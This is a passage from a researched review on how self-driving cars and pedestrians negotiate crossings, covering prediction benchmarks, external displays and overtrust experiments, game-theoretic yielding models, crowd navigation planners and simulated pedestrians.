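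Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) makes the strongest case for testing predictors on recorded data. It argues that earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training goal, which could hide a real relationship between test scores and driving. Waymo kept the design fixed and varied only the scale of the model and its training. As training compute grew, errors on recorded data fell, and so did failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations, where some of the other road users reacted to the car.

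That is good evidence that developers can use recorded tests to compare versions of one design. But the agreement is partly due to how Waymo defined failure. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, and recorded tests also reward imitating the human driver. Waymo also used closed-loop tests to adjust every model to roughly the same assertiveness, which removed the kind of difference that seems to have lowered SafeDrive's ranking.

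The studies suggest that a lower displacement error is a reasonable sign of progress within one family of models but a poor way to choose between families. None of them used a crossing predictor such as ADAPT to control a car, so there is no comparable figure for how much a 0.01 gain in F1 would improve driving.

Recorded tests are also fast and give the same result every time, while a closed-loop evaluation can take hours for each model. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gets closer to closed-loop results with less computation by adding a second stage, which tests the car again from artificial views of places it might have reached. Its scores correlated strongly with those from full simulation across many planners.

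Recordings are also good for finding faults. Azarmi and colleagues could swap the speeds in a scene without changing the pedestrian, which nobody can do on a street. Recordings also show real people, while a closed-loop simulation needs artificial pedestrians. If those pedestrians hesitate differently from real people, a car can score well by learning to deal with behaviour it will never meet.

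## Should the car say what it will do, or show it by moving?

A self-driving car can show a pedestrian that it will let them go first by braking, by using an external display, or both. In experiments, people rely mainly on the car's movement. A display can convey the car's intention earlier, but only if people notice it and its message is accurate.

### What designers have put on cars

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on external displays from 2014 to 2025. Lights and screens dominate the research:

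| Type of display | Publications | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | 163 | A pulsing band around the car, a brake light on the front |
| Screens | 153 | The word "WALK", a symbol of a walking figure |
| Human-like features | 47 | Jaguar's artificial eyes, Semcon's smiling car |
| Sound | 44 | Kia's warning sounds aimed at a pedestrian |
| Projections on the road | 37 | A zebra crossing of light from a Mercedes-Benz concept car |

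Smaller numbers of publications cover devices that pedestrians would wear or carry (27) and equipment at the roadside (15).

Each type has drawbacks. People have to learn what an abstract light means. Text is clearer, but only to those who know the language. Bad weather and poor lighting weaken every visual signal, and traffic noise can drown out a sound. Human-like displays may win more trust than those modelled on conventional road signalling, as *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (2023) found when it compared one of each, but extra trust is useful only if the car is trustworthy.

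### A plan or an instruction

A display can state the car's plan ("stopping") or instruct the pedestrian ("walk"). The two are easy to confuse when the display uses no words. *External human–machine interfaces* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) describes studies in which people couldn't tell whether an arrow, a red lamp, or even the word "GO" referred to the car or to them.

People understand instructions such as "WALK" quickly and without training. But standards bodies and many human-factors experts advise against them, because a second vehicle may be arriving in the next lane, or the wrong pedestrian may act on the message. De Winter and Dodou reply that pedestrian lights also give instructions, and that a car could safely do the same if it could determine that the road was clear.

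A car can show "stopping" based on its own plan alone, but showing "walk" also requires knowing what every other vehicle near the crossing will do. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch found that most earlier reviews favour stating the car's plan, even though pedestrians in some experiments prefer instructions.

The difference between "I am stopping" and "you can go" may matter less to pedestrians than to designers, since someone waiting to cross can easily take the first message to mean the second.

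### Braking as a message

Engineers can also design the car's movement to communicate. Suppose the car is 36 metres from the woman, travelling at 30 km/h, and will stop two metres short of her. It could brake evenly at about 1 m/s². After one second, its time to arrival would have fallen from 4.3 to 3.8 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds if it hadn't braked. She would have to notice that half-second difference.

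The car could instead brake at 3 m/s² for the first second and then ease off. It would then be travelling at 19 km/h with 29 metres left, so its time to arrival would rise to 5.5 seconds, a change that is much easier to see. Braking at only about 0.5 m/s² would be enough to stop in the remaining distance. If the woman set off at that point, she would clear the lane in 2.5 seconds and the car wouldn't have to stop. This technique has a limit, because people draw back from a car that brakes harshly.

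Stopping well short of the crossing works in a similar way, because a driver who meant to keep going wouldn't leave such a visible gap. In the virtual-reality experiments described earlier, people started crossing sooner when the car stopped further away.

Braking is also harder to fake than a light, because a car that slows has already begun to yield and loses time by doing so. A light doesn't delay the car, and it can stay on while the car drives through. Still, braking doesn't prove that the car is yielding to a particular pedestrian, since it may be slowing for someone else.

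Less familiar movements work poorly. In a study that de Winter and Dodou describe, Sripada and colleagues (2021) showed 1,104 people animations of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. Moving towards the pedestrian made people slightly more likely to expect a stop, but few understood the signal. Many thought the car was avoiding them or had made an error. Unusual movements would therefore need common rules and some public education, just as displays do.

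### What a display could add

De Winter and Dodou give five arguments for displays. The most important is that a display can show what a car has decided to do before the car does it. A human driver has no signal for "I am about to slow down", but a driverless car has already computed its plan and could show it.

Their main evidence is a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues (2019), in which 28 people watched approaching cars and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The cars had either no display or one of four: a front brake light, a smile, the word "WALK" or a moving strip of light. Cars that yielded began to brake 35 metres away and stopped 7.5 metres away. The display changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 metres away.

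All four displays made people feel safer when the car was going to stop and less safe when it wasn't. The benefit was greatest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car started braking. But between 50 and 35 metres the display was the only evidence that the car would yield, so people benefited most when they believed it without being able to check.

People also say they want displays, which is the second argument. In the same experiment, 23 of the 28 participants ranked the car without a display last. Opinions from real traffic are favourable but less enthusiastic:

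- Monzel and colleagues (2021) fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), 197 staff rated the frequency of good experiences at 3.35 and of bad ones at 1.99.
- Forke and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 people who had met an automated shuttle with a display. Seventeen thought such communication was necessary and eight thought it helpful, but 14 said it hadn't made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

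Liking a display is therefore weak evidence that it changes what people do.

Third, besides showing whether the car will stop, a display could show that software is driving or that the car has detected someone. Epke and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated car that answered a pedestrian's hand gesture with "I SEE YOU". People stopped gesturing sooner because they knew the car had understood. The weakness of this message is that a car can detect someone and still not stop.

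The fourth argument is that displays could replace eye contact. Uttley and colleagues (2020) found that pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of the encounters they observed in a car park. But cars in a car park are slow and close, and the earlier experiments on gaze suggest that eye contact matters much less elsewhere.

Finally, movement alone can mislead. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) analysed 56 crashes at European junctions, 20 involving pedestrians and 36 involving cyclists. In 36 of the 56 crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them too. An early signal might have prevented some of these crashes, but so might a car that reliably detects people and slows down, as de Winter and Dodou acknowledge.

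### Do people notice displays on real streets?

De Winter and Dodou also give three arguments against displays. One is that people can already learn what they need to know from the car's movement, as the ghost-driver studies described earlier suggest. Moore and colleagues (2019) found that pedestrians usually crossed without noticing the features of an automated car.

Displays seem to attract little attention on busy streets. Cefkin and colleagues (2019) tested a light strip that showed the car's intention, and pedestrians in a busy urban area often didn't notice it. Shutko and colleagues (2018) used a car with a hidden driver, and pedestrians looked at it no more often with a display than without one.

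Supporters can reply that these displays were new to the people who encountered them. Most pedestrians Cefkin and colleagues interviewed liked the idea and said they would pay more attention once they were used to it. Nobody can test that prediction until displays are common.

Several differences probably explain the contrast with virtual reality. In a typical simulator study, one pedestrian with no errand or companion to think about meets one car and sees the same display repeatedly, often after researchers have explained it. The measures also tend to differ. According to the reviews that Tran, Dey and Tomitsch analysed, much of the most convincing evidence comes from laboratories and uses objective measures such as reaction time, while studies of physical prototypes in traffic often rely on people's ratings. Only ten of the publications they classified dealt with automated vehicles in service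 or in tests on public roads, so the evidence from streets is limited as well as less favourable.

Another objection is that designers can't agree on a signal. Dey and colleagues had counted 70 designs by mid-2019. Many designers recommend cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, but people can mistake some shades for green. The usual reply is that people learn a new signal after a few encounters, and that regulators could choose one design. Regulators gradually standardised turn signals, which began as optional additions to hand signals.

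The third objection is that displays can distract people, confuse them or make them too trusting. The experimental evidence is clearest for overtrust.

### Eighteen true signals and a false one

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested what happens when a reliable display fails. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 stood in a nine-metre-long room at the University of Leeds with a virtual street projected around them. They could walk freely and see their own bodies.

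In each of 50 trials, the participant stood beside a single-lane road, and an automated car came round a corner 73 metres away at 48 km/h. Some cars braked from 43 or 33 metres away and stopped three metres short of the participant, while others drove past. In three-quarters of the trials in which the car yielded, a band of white light around it pulsed. In one group, the band lit up a second before the car began to brake, and in the other a second after.

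The researchers told participants that the car was yielding if the band was on, and that it might or might not yield if the band was off. They made the band brighter after some people in pilot tests overlooked it.

During the first 36 trials, the band lit up 18 times and the car yielded every time. People crossed earlier, felt safer and trusted the car more when the band was on. In trial 37, the band lit up when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at full speed.

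Of the 53 people in the main analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed, and it hit some of them. Others noticed in time and stepped back, so more than 36% may have stepped out. At that speed, the car covered the 38 metres in 2.8 seconds. Crossing the 4.2-metre lane takes three seconds at an ordinary walking pace, so even someone who set off as soon as the band lit up would have needed to hurry.

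The band was almost certainly the cause. Twelve earlier cars had driven past without lighting it, and only four of the 53 people were ever on the road when one of those cars passed. The analysis left out seven participants who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding, but including them gave broadly the same results.

Ten of the 28 people who had usually seen the band light up before the car braked stepped out, almost the same share as the nine of 25 with the late signal. The researchers had expected more people to step out in the early-signal group. People with the late signal had always been able to see the car slowing when the band came on, yet many of them hadn't learned to look for it.

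Trust fell sharply after the false signal, then recovered almost at once, though not completely in the early-signal group. When the display failed again after 12 more ordinary trials, nobody in the early-signal group was on the road, compared with five of the 25 people in the late-signal group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that people with the early signal had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing, while those with the late signal had no time to check and still benefit from it. They hadn't predicted this difference, and it rests on five people, so the experiment needs repeating.

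A display that was wrong one time in 20 would still have a 40% chance of producing 18 true signals in a row. A record of 18 out of 18 is therefore far too little evidence to justify stepping in front of a car at 48 km/h, especially when a pedestrian could check the signal by glancing at the car's speed. The researchers had also told the participants what the light meant, which gave them another reason to believe it.

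The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen on a street. The simulator had no sound or real danger and showed only one car at a time, all of which could make people less careful. In real traffic, many pedestrians might not notice the band, which would protect them from a false signal but also make a true one useless. The more pedestrians notice and rely on a display, the more it can help them, but the more dangerous its failures become. AI agents that announce their plans raise a similar problem.

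The failure could also happen on a real road, where a car might light its band for one pedestrian and stop as signaled, but only after passing another who thought the signal was for her. The band signaled only that the car was yielding and didn't tell anyone to cross, so the result suggests that avoiding instructions isn't enough to prevent overtrust.

### When the display contradicts the car

A display can also fail repeatedly. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed videos of a car in a car park to 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77. The car approached at 15 km/h and either drove straight on or began turning into an empty parking space that the viewer was about to walk across. A steady cyan light bar in the windscreen meant only that the car was driving itself, while a light sweeping from side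 to side meant it would give way to the pedestrian.

The display matched the car's movement in the first 18 videos. In the next 18, it contradicted the movement six times. Sometimes it signalled that the car would give way, but the car drove straight on, and sometimes it gave no such signal, but the car turned in.

| Average rating (1–7) | Before the videos | After 18 correct signals | After 12 correct and 6 false signals |
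|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the display | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Feeling of safety | not asked | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Trust fell below its starting point, but only to the middle of the scale, even though a third of the latest signals had been wrong. Older people trusted the display more than younger people did (5.2 against 4.3, averaged over all three stages), and their opinion of its usefulness fell less after the errors. That is a concern because older pedestrians are more likely to suffer severe injuries if a car hits them. But participants only rated videos, so the study can't show whether older people would also be more likely to step out.

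In both experiments, a false signal reduced trust, but only after people had seen it fail. Designers could reduce the risk by linking the display to the brakes, so that the light comes on only once the car has begun to slow. That would prevent the failure in the Leeds experiment, but it would give up the early warning that helped De Clercq's participants most. Linking the light to the brakes also wouldn't help if the car was slowing for someone else.

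### Whom is the message for?

Most experiments use one car and one pedestrian, so the question of whom a signal is for doesn't arise. On a street, a light meant for a woman at the kerb is also visible to a cyclist, a driver waiting to turn and another pedestrian further along. She may also see several cars with different signals. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch count 43 publications on encounters with several people or vehicles, most of them recent.

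Patents from the ride-hailing companies Lyft and Uber describe displays that adapt to where each person is. Researchers have also proposed augmented-reality glasses that give each pedestrian a personal message, but those would help only people who wear them.

Another approach is to use one signal that means the same to everyone. Colley, Kopp and colleagues tested this in *eHMI for All* (2026), using virtual reality with 40 people aged 21 to 30. Each participant acted as a pedestrian, a cyclist and the driver of an ordinary car, with and without other people nearby. The automated cars always yielded. In half of the trials, they had a cyan band on all four sides that blinked to show they were yielding.

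The band improved people's ratings in all three roles. Average trust rose from 3.0 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, and perceived safety rose from 0.6 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to +3. The effects on behaviour were less consistent:

| Role | Time before entering the road or junction, without the band | With the band |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclist | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |
| Pedestrian | No significant difference | No significant difference |

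Drivers may have benefited because they faced a deadlock, in which each of three cars had to give way to another. In two of the three cycling conditions, cyclists looked at the automated cars more when the band was present, which may be why they entered the junction later.

Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups, and their results support this for how people feel about cars that yield. Because every automated car yielded, the experiment couldn't show whether anyone trusted the band too much. It was also a weak test of whether people understand the signal without help, because the researchers had told participants that the band would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross. Some participants complained that the signal came too late, and the researchers recommend showing it three to five seconds before the car would arrive.

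A car could also reserve its display for moments of confusion. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built a display that lights up only when the car and the pedestrian seem to have conflicting plans. A model trained on 275 real encounters gives each of them a score, *s*, from their positions and speeds. The score is close to 1 if that party seems likely to go first and close to 0 if it seems likely to yield. The system then calculates how well the two plans fit together:

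cooperation = s_car(1 − s_pedestrian) + s_pedestrian(1 − s_car)

The display lights up when cooperation is below 0.9. If the car scores 0.95 and the pedestrian 0.05, cooperation is about 0.91. They agree that the car will go first, so the display stays off. If both score 0.1, each is waiting for the other and cooperation is only 0.18, so the display lights up.

In virtual reality, 32 people met cars with this display, with no display, or with one that always lit up 25 metres away. The message was "WALK" if the car was yielding and "DON'T WALK" if it wasn't. With a yielding car, the averages were:

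| | No display | Fixed-distance display | Adaptive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first look to crossing | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Time spent looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Attention to other traffic, self-rated (0–10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

The fixed-distance display distracted people more than the adaptive one. When the car didn't yield, the fixed-distance display drew more glances than the other two conditions, and people again said they paid less attention to the rest of the traffic. They also tended to leave a smaller time margin to an ordinary car in the other lane. A display about one car can therefore put pedestrians in more danger from another.

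The adaptive display's advantages are less certain. It lit up in every trial in which the car yielded, so in those trials it differed from the fixed display only in timing. People started crossing 0.65 seconds sooner with the adaptive display, but given the reported spread of the results, this difference could easily be chance. When the car didn't yield, the adaptive display stayed off in 15 of 32 trials, and people left smaller margins to the automated car than with the fixed display, which Sun and colleagues attribute to fewer warnings. Keeping the display off reduces distraction, but it relies on the car's reading of the pedestrian, which is least dependable when she is standing still.

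### What has reached the street

Few of these ideas have been used in practice. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch found 29 concept designs for passenger cars but only ten deployments, and some of those barely used a display. They describe a funnel in which researchers and designers try almost everything, companies deploy a few simple lights and sounds, and regulators permit fewer still.

In 2020 Waymo added a dome of LEDs to the roof of its cars so that passengers could find the right one. By 2023 the dome could also show symbols warning that a pedestrian was crossing or that passengers were getting in or out, and it could alert cyclists that a door was about to open. Zoox kept to coloured lights and ordinary indicators. The review found no publicly documented, widely used displays on the cars of Baidu Apollo or Pony.ai in China, which rely mainly on movement.

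Regulators have concentrated on marker lamps, which show that software is driving. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise ones. Singapore's 2024 rules require distinctive lighting in automated mode, and it is the only country in the review with a law in force specifically for automated vehicles. China had drafted a marker lamp standard but had not adopted it by the time of the review. The engineering body SAE has published a recommended practice for them.

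Older lighting rules further limit the signals a car can use. The United States and Canada restrict the colour and flashing of vehicle lamps, and a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols in road projections. None of the binding rules listed in the review prescribes a signal for yielding, the message that most of the experiments above tested.

A marker lamp would help the woman at the kerb make sense of a car whose "driver" is looking at a phone, but it wouldn't show her whether the car was going to stop. It might also make her less careful. In a study that Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite, some pedestrians worried that people who knew a car was driving itself would trust it too much and pay less attention.

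## How do a car and a pedestrian settle who goes first?

A pedestrian's decision to cross depends partly on what the car does. She will probably wait if the car holds its speed and cross if it slows early. A predictor trained on recordings of human drivers gives a single probability that she will cross, which averages the two cases according to how often those drivers yielded. To choose well between holding its speed and slowing, the car needs a separate prediction of what she would do in each case.

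### The freezing robot

Many planners treat people as moving obstacles. They forecast where each person will be and look for a path that avoids all those places.

Suppose the car has stopped two metres short of the woman, and she hasn't moved. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² and is 4.5 metres long, it needs about 2.5 seconds to get completely past her, and she could step into its path in less than one. If its planner must avoid every place she could be, the car can't set off until she leaves, and she may be waiting for the car to leave.

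Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) explains how it arises. Predictions of where a person will walk get less certain further into the future, so the area the robot must avoid around that person keeps growing. In a crowd, these areas merge and block every route. The robot then stops or makes evasive movements that can be dangerous.

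More accurate forecasts keep a robot from freezing only in sparse crowds. Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of everyone's path. When people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, although they would move apart to let it through. In one test, the robot hit a wall while moving to avoid people.

People get through crowds because everyone makes a little room. Trautman's solution is to forecast all the paths together, including the robot's. The planner multiplies the probabilities of the individual paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

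1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α close to 1, the factor is close to zero when two paths meet, so the planner treats that combination of paths as very unlikely. In the most probable combination, everyone bends their path slightly, and the robot follows the path it has there.

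In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested ways of steering a robot through a university cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd.

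The lesson applies only partly to cars, because a car that relies on people to make room is dangerous when someone doesn't. A car can account for people's cooperation when choosing what to try, but it must still be able to stop.

### A game with two good outcomes

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose the car and the woman each decide once, at the same moment, whether to go or wait. The payoffs are illustrative:

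| | She goes | She waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −100 each | Car 0, woman −1 |
| Car waits | Car −1, woman 0 | −2 each |

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria: the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the pedestrian goes and the car waits. Both work well, but the players can't work out from the game alone which one to expect.

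There is also a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random with the same odds. Let p be the probability that the other side goes. Going then has an expected payoff of −100p, and waiting has −p − 2(1 − p), or p − 2. A player is willing to choose at random only if the two are equal:

−100p = p − 2, so p = 2/101

Each side therefore goes about 2% of the time. Both wait in 96% of encounters, one goes while the other waits in only 4%, and both go in about one in 2,550. Each side loses 1.98 on average. If a rule always made the same side wait, that side would lose only 1.

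People don't really choose this way. If the woman's loss from a crash were 10,000 and the car's still only 100, the car's probability of going in this equilibrium would fall to 2 in 10,001 and hers wouldn't change, because each side's probability must keep the other indifferent between going and waiting. On real streets, the more vulnerable party usually gives way. Still, the calculation shows how two cautious strangers with no other information can both wait for each other.

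Signals can shorten that wait. The adaptive display that Sun and colleagues tested cut the average hesitation in front of a yielding car from 5.6 seconds to 3.5.

Now suppose the car always waits. The woman gets 0 by going and −2 by waiting, so she always goes. This ends the stand-off, but the car always goes second. She would have a reason to wait only if the car went more than 2 times in 101. Human drivers easily exceed that rate. In the Austin recordings, they failed to yield in 13% of encounters.

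### What law, custom and repetition change

Laws and customs help by leading both sides to expect the same outcome. If both expect the pedestrian to go first at a zebra crossing, neither gains by doing anything else. A fine for drivers who don't yield gives them another reason to follow the rule. But custom can override the law. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, observes that on most streets pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way.

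On a street, unlike in the one-shot game, the car and the pedestrian can also watch each other. If the car brakes early, the woman can see that it is yielding, and her best response is to go. She can also settle the matter first by stepping off the kerb, which makes braking the car's best response.

People can learn how a car tends to behave from repeated encounters. This matters especially for self-driving cars, because many of them run the same software, so a pedestrian who meets one learns something about the others. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally* (2023) models repeated encounters between a person and an autonomous car as a leader-follower game and uses a driving simulator to study how much it matters that people can infer the car's policy.

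A random policy is hard to infer. If cars did not yield 2 times in 101, more than a third of people who had met 50 of them would have seen every one yield, and could reasonably conclude that the cars always do. People could learn a fixed rule much faster, for example that cars yield at every marked crossing but elsewhere only to someone who has already stepped out.

### Will people take advantage of cautious cars?

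*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses the economist's game of "chicken" to conclude that pedestrians will go first when they meet a self-driving car. In the game, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian facing a human driver usually gives way because she has far more to lose and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law. As long as it can see her and has room to brake, she can step out safely, and once she knows this she has no reason to wait.

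Millard-Ball expects this to slow cars down in dense city centres, so more people will walk or cycle. Slower cars would not necessarily make the city worse. Planners could respond by fencing off the road and enforcing jaywalking laws, or they could give more of the street to pedestrians.

The argument applies only while the car has room to stop, which at 30 km/h means about 16 metres for comfortable braking. Its importance also depends on how often people cross. A full stop delays the car by about six seconds, including the time the pedestrian takes to cross the lane. A kilometre at 30 km/h takes two minutes, so 20 such stops would double the journey time. That could happen in a busy centre but is very unlikely in a quiet suburb. Several people crossing together need only one stop.

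The model also leaves out courtesy and the pedestrian's doubt about whether the car has seen her. But that doubt may fade quickly. In the Leeds experiment, the people who stepped out on a false signal had come to rely on the car after only 18 correct signals, and weren't trying to exploit it. Robotaxis now meet enough pedestrians to test the argument.

### Cars that don't always yield

One proposed remedy is a car that sometimes does not give way. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, describe a model called Sequential Chicken. The car and the pedestrian each move along a row of squares toward a shared point. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. The model penalizes slowing down for the time lost, and penalizes reaching the shared point together much more heavily.

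The model works backwards from the end. If the car is y squares away and the pedestrian x, their choices lead to one of four positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | y − 1, x − 1 | y − 1, x − 2 |
| Car fast | y − 2, x − 1 | y − 2, x − 2 |

Given the values of these four positions, the model can solve the choice between slow and fast as a small game like the one above. The solution gives the value of the current position, and repeating this step gives the values of earlier positions, back to the start. When the two sides are equally close, each becomes more likely to yield as they approach, up to a probability of one half. If one slows and the other doesn't, the tie is broken and the faster one goes first. There remains a small chance that neither yields, and that threat gives each side a reason to give way.

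Camara and Fox consider it unethical to program a car to hit people occasionally. They suggest replacing the threat with smaller, more frequent penalties, such as the car coming close enough to make a pushy pedestrian uncomfortable. They also mention horns and water jets as options under debate.

Experiments have produced very different estimates of how much people want to avoid a collision. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, their choices implied that a collision was only about as bad as losing three seconds. With a virtual car, the equivalent time loss was close to infinite.

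In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test with a physical vehicle. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and carried a safety operator who could stop it at any time. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings, taking small steps so that they slowed down in a similar proportion to the vehicle. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the recorded conflict states. The model fitted their behaviour best when it treated a collision as being as bad as a three-second delay, whereas the vehicle's software assumed 100 seconds.

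People would clearly give up more than three seconds to avoid being hit by a car in traffic, but this vehicle was too slow to do much harm, and everyone knew that the operator would step in. The participants in the three emergency stops said they had been deliberately testing the operator and wouldn't otherwise have been so aggressive. Their behaviour is a small example of what Millard-Ball predicts.

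The fit is also weak evidence for the game theory. People yielded more as they got closer to the vehicle, but many other models would predict that, and Soni and Fox compared only versions of their own model. Within a metre of the collision point, their model predicts people yield about half the time, but almost all of them yielded.

A car can make progress without threatening anyone at random. It can keep going when a pedestrian who stepped out would be too close for it to stop comfortably, and still brake as hard as possible if she does step out. Pedestrians could learn this rule by watching, and it never requires the car to hit someone it could have avoided.

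### Planning for the car's own influence

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, build the other person's response into the plan. For each action u_R that the car could take in situation x, the planner estimates the person's response, u_H*, by assuming that the person roughly maximises a reward of their own. It then chooses the action with the best overall result for the car:

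maximise R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car changing lanes merges behind the driver in the next lane if its planner treats that driver as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead if the planner predicts that the driver will brake. At a junction, the planner found that reversing slightly would get the other driver to go first, though nobody had programmed this as a signal.

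A car can also act to learn about the people around it. In *Information gathering actions over human internal state* (2016), the car nudges towards another driver's lane to find out how that person drives. In simulation and in a user study, this worked significantly better than passively observing the driver.

The drivers in these examples have brakes and a metal shell, which a pedestrian lacks. At the kerb, the car could test the woman's intentions by easing off to see whether she starts to cross, or by creeping forward to see whether she backs away. Creeping forward puts pressure on her, and her response is hard to interpret because she might step back for fear of being hit even if she wanted to cross. Someone old or unsteady would probably back away most often, so the car would keep taking priority from the people who find crossing hardest.

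A planner that maximises only the car's reward would learn that people give way under pressure and use that to save time. To prevent this, designers can include the other person's delay and discomfort in the reward, and let the car probe the person's intentions only when it can still stop if they don't respond as expected.

### When to go, stop or probe

The payoffs from the game also give a simple decision rule. Let p now be the probability that the woman will step out if the car carries on. If the car goes, it loses 100p on average. If it stops, it loses 1 when she crosses and 2 when she doesn't, an average of p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. With only these two options, the car should go when p is below 2/101, the same figure as before.

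The third option is to slow down, watch her and then decide. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h for a second and speeding up again loses about 0.7 seconds. A full stop loses about six, so slowing down counts as roughly 0.1 on this scale. If the car can then tell what she will do, it stops only when she is going to cross, and the expected total is 0.1 + p.

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
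| Go | 100p | Below 0.1% |
| Probe | 0.1 + p | Between 0.1% and 95% |
| Stop | 2 − p | Above 95% |

Suppose the loss is C for a wrong "go", Y for stopping for someone who crosses, D for stopping for nothing, and k for a probe. If p is the probability that the pedestrian will cross, the car should go when p is below k/(C − Y), stop when p is above 1 − k/D, and probe in between.

Real probes are less reliable. Suppose one in twenty people who are about to cross look as if they will stay, and the car drives on, incurring the full penalty of 100. Probing is then the best choice only up to about a 27% probability that the person will cross. Above that, the car should stop. The true limit is probably higher, because the car is moving more slowly when it makes the mistake.

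The consequences of a wrong "go" also depend on distance. While the car still has room to stop gently, it can keep going and watch the pedestrian with almost no downside, so the rule matters most shortly before the last comfortable moment to brake.

These figures are only illustrative, but the threshold for driving on would be low with any figures that reflect how serious a collision is. Even in the PIE samples where the car was going faster than 30 km/h, nearly 4% of pedestrians crossed in front of it. A predictor whose probabilities are off by several percentage points can't tell a 0.1% chance from a 2% chance, so it can't justify keeping up speed while passing someone who may be about to cross. The rule also leaves out the woman's own delay, and counting it would be another reason to ease off.

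### A simulated pedestrian that hesitates

Developers can't test such rules on real people thousands of times, so they need simulated pedestrians that react to the car. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained one in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

The simulated pedestrian has human-like limits. In each lane, it perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles within 70 metres, and its estimates of their distance are noisy. A filter uses these estimates to work out each vehicle's speed and acceleration. Every 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back, and a change of movement takes effect after a further delay of 0.35 seconds on average.

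It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that trades safety against time and effort:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Completing the full width of the crossing, paid gradually | +5 |
| Being hit | −120 |
| Coming within 3 metres of a vehicle without being hit | −3 |
| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Choosing to run | −0.5 |
| Choosing to step back | −0.1 |

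The simulated pedestrian learned to hesitate at the kerb and to retreat after stepping out, without being programmed to do either. It learned both because its view of the traffic is uncertain and it can revise its decision. By contrast, the pedestrian in the evidence-accumulation model described earlier makes a single decision to start crossing.

Wang and colleagues checked the model against ten patterns from studies of real pedestrians. They used 6,000 simulated crossings for behaviour in ordinary traffic, and controlled tests of 100 trials for the effects of waiting, gaps and braking. The model generally changed its behaviour in the same direction as people do:

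- **Before crossing:** It hesitated more in dense traffic and eventually accepted gaps that it had at first refused. It also reproduced the four effects of time to arrival, speed and stopping distance that the earlier bounded-optimality model had to match.
- **On the road:** It retreated to the kerb more often in dense traffic, and ran or stepped back more when a vehicle was less than five seconds away.
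- **Across several lanes:** It usually crossed in one go when traffic was light, and more often paused along the way when traffic was heavy.

Some of these checks are easy to pass, because any pedestrian that tries not to be hit will pause more often in heavy traffic. The impatience result is hard to judge, because the evidence on whether waiting makes real people take more risks is mixed. The effects of speed and stopping distance are harder tests, and for those Wang and colleagues compared the model with data from the earlier virtual-reality experiment with 20 people. The model matched the trends but not the exact crossing times.

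The model also crosses far more recklessly than a real person. In 10,000 test crossings, it reached the other side 82.3% of the time, failed to cross within a minute 10.2% of the time and was hit 7.5% of the time. At that rate, someone who crossed four roads a day would be hit about twice a week. CARLA's standard pedestrian did much worse and was hit in 23.3% of its crossings.

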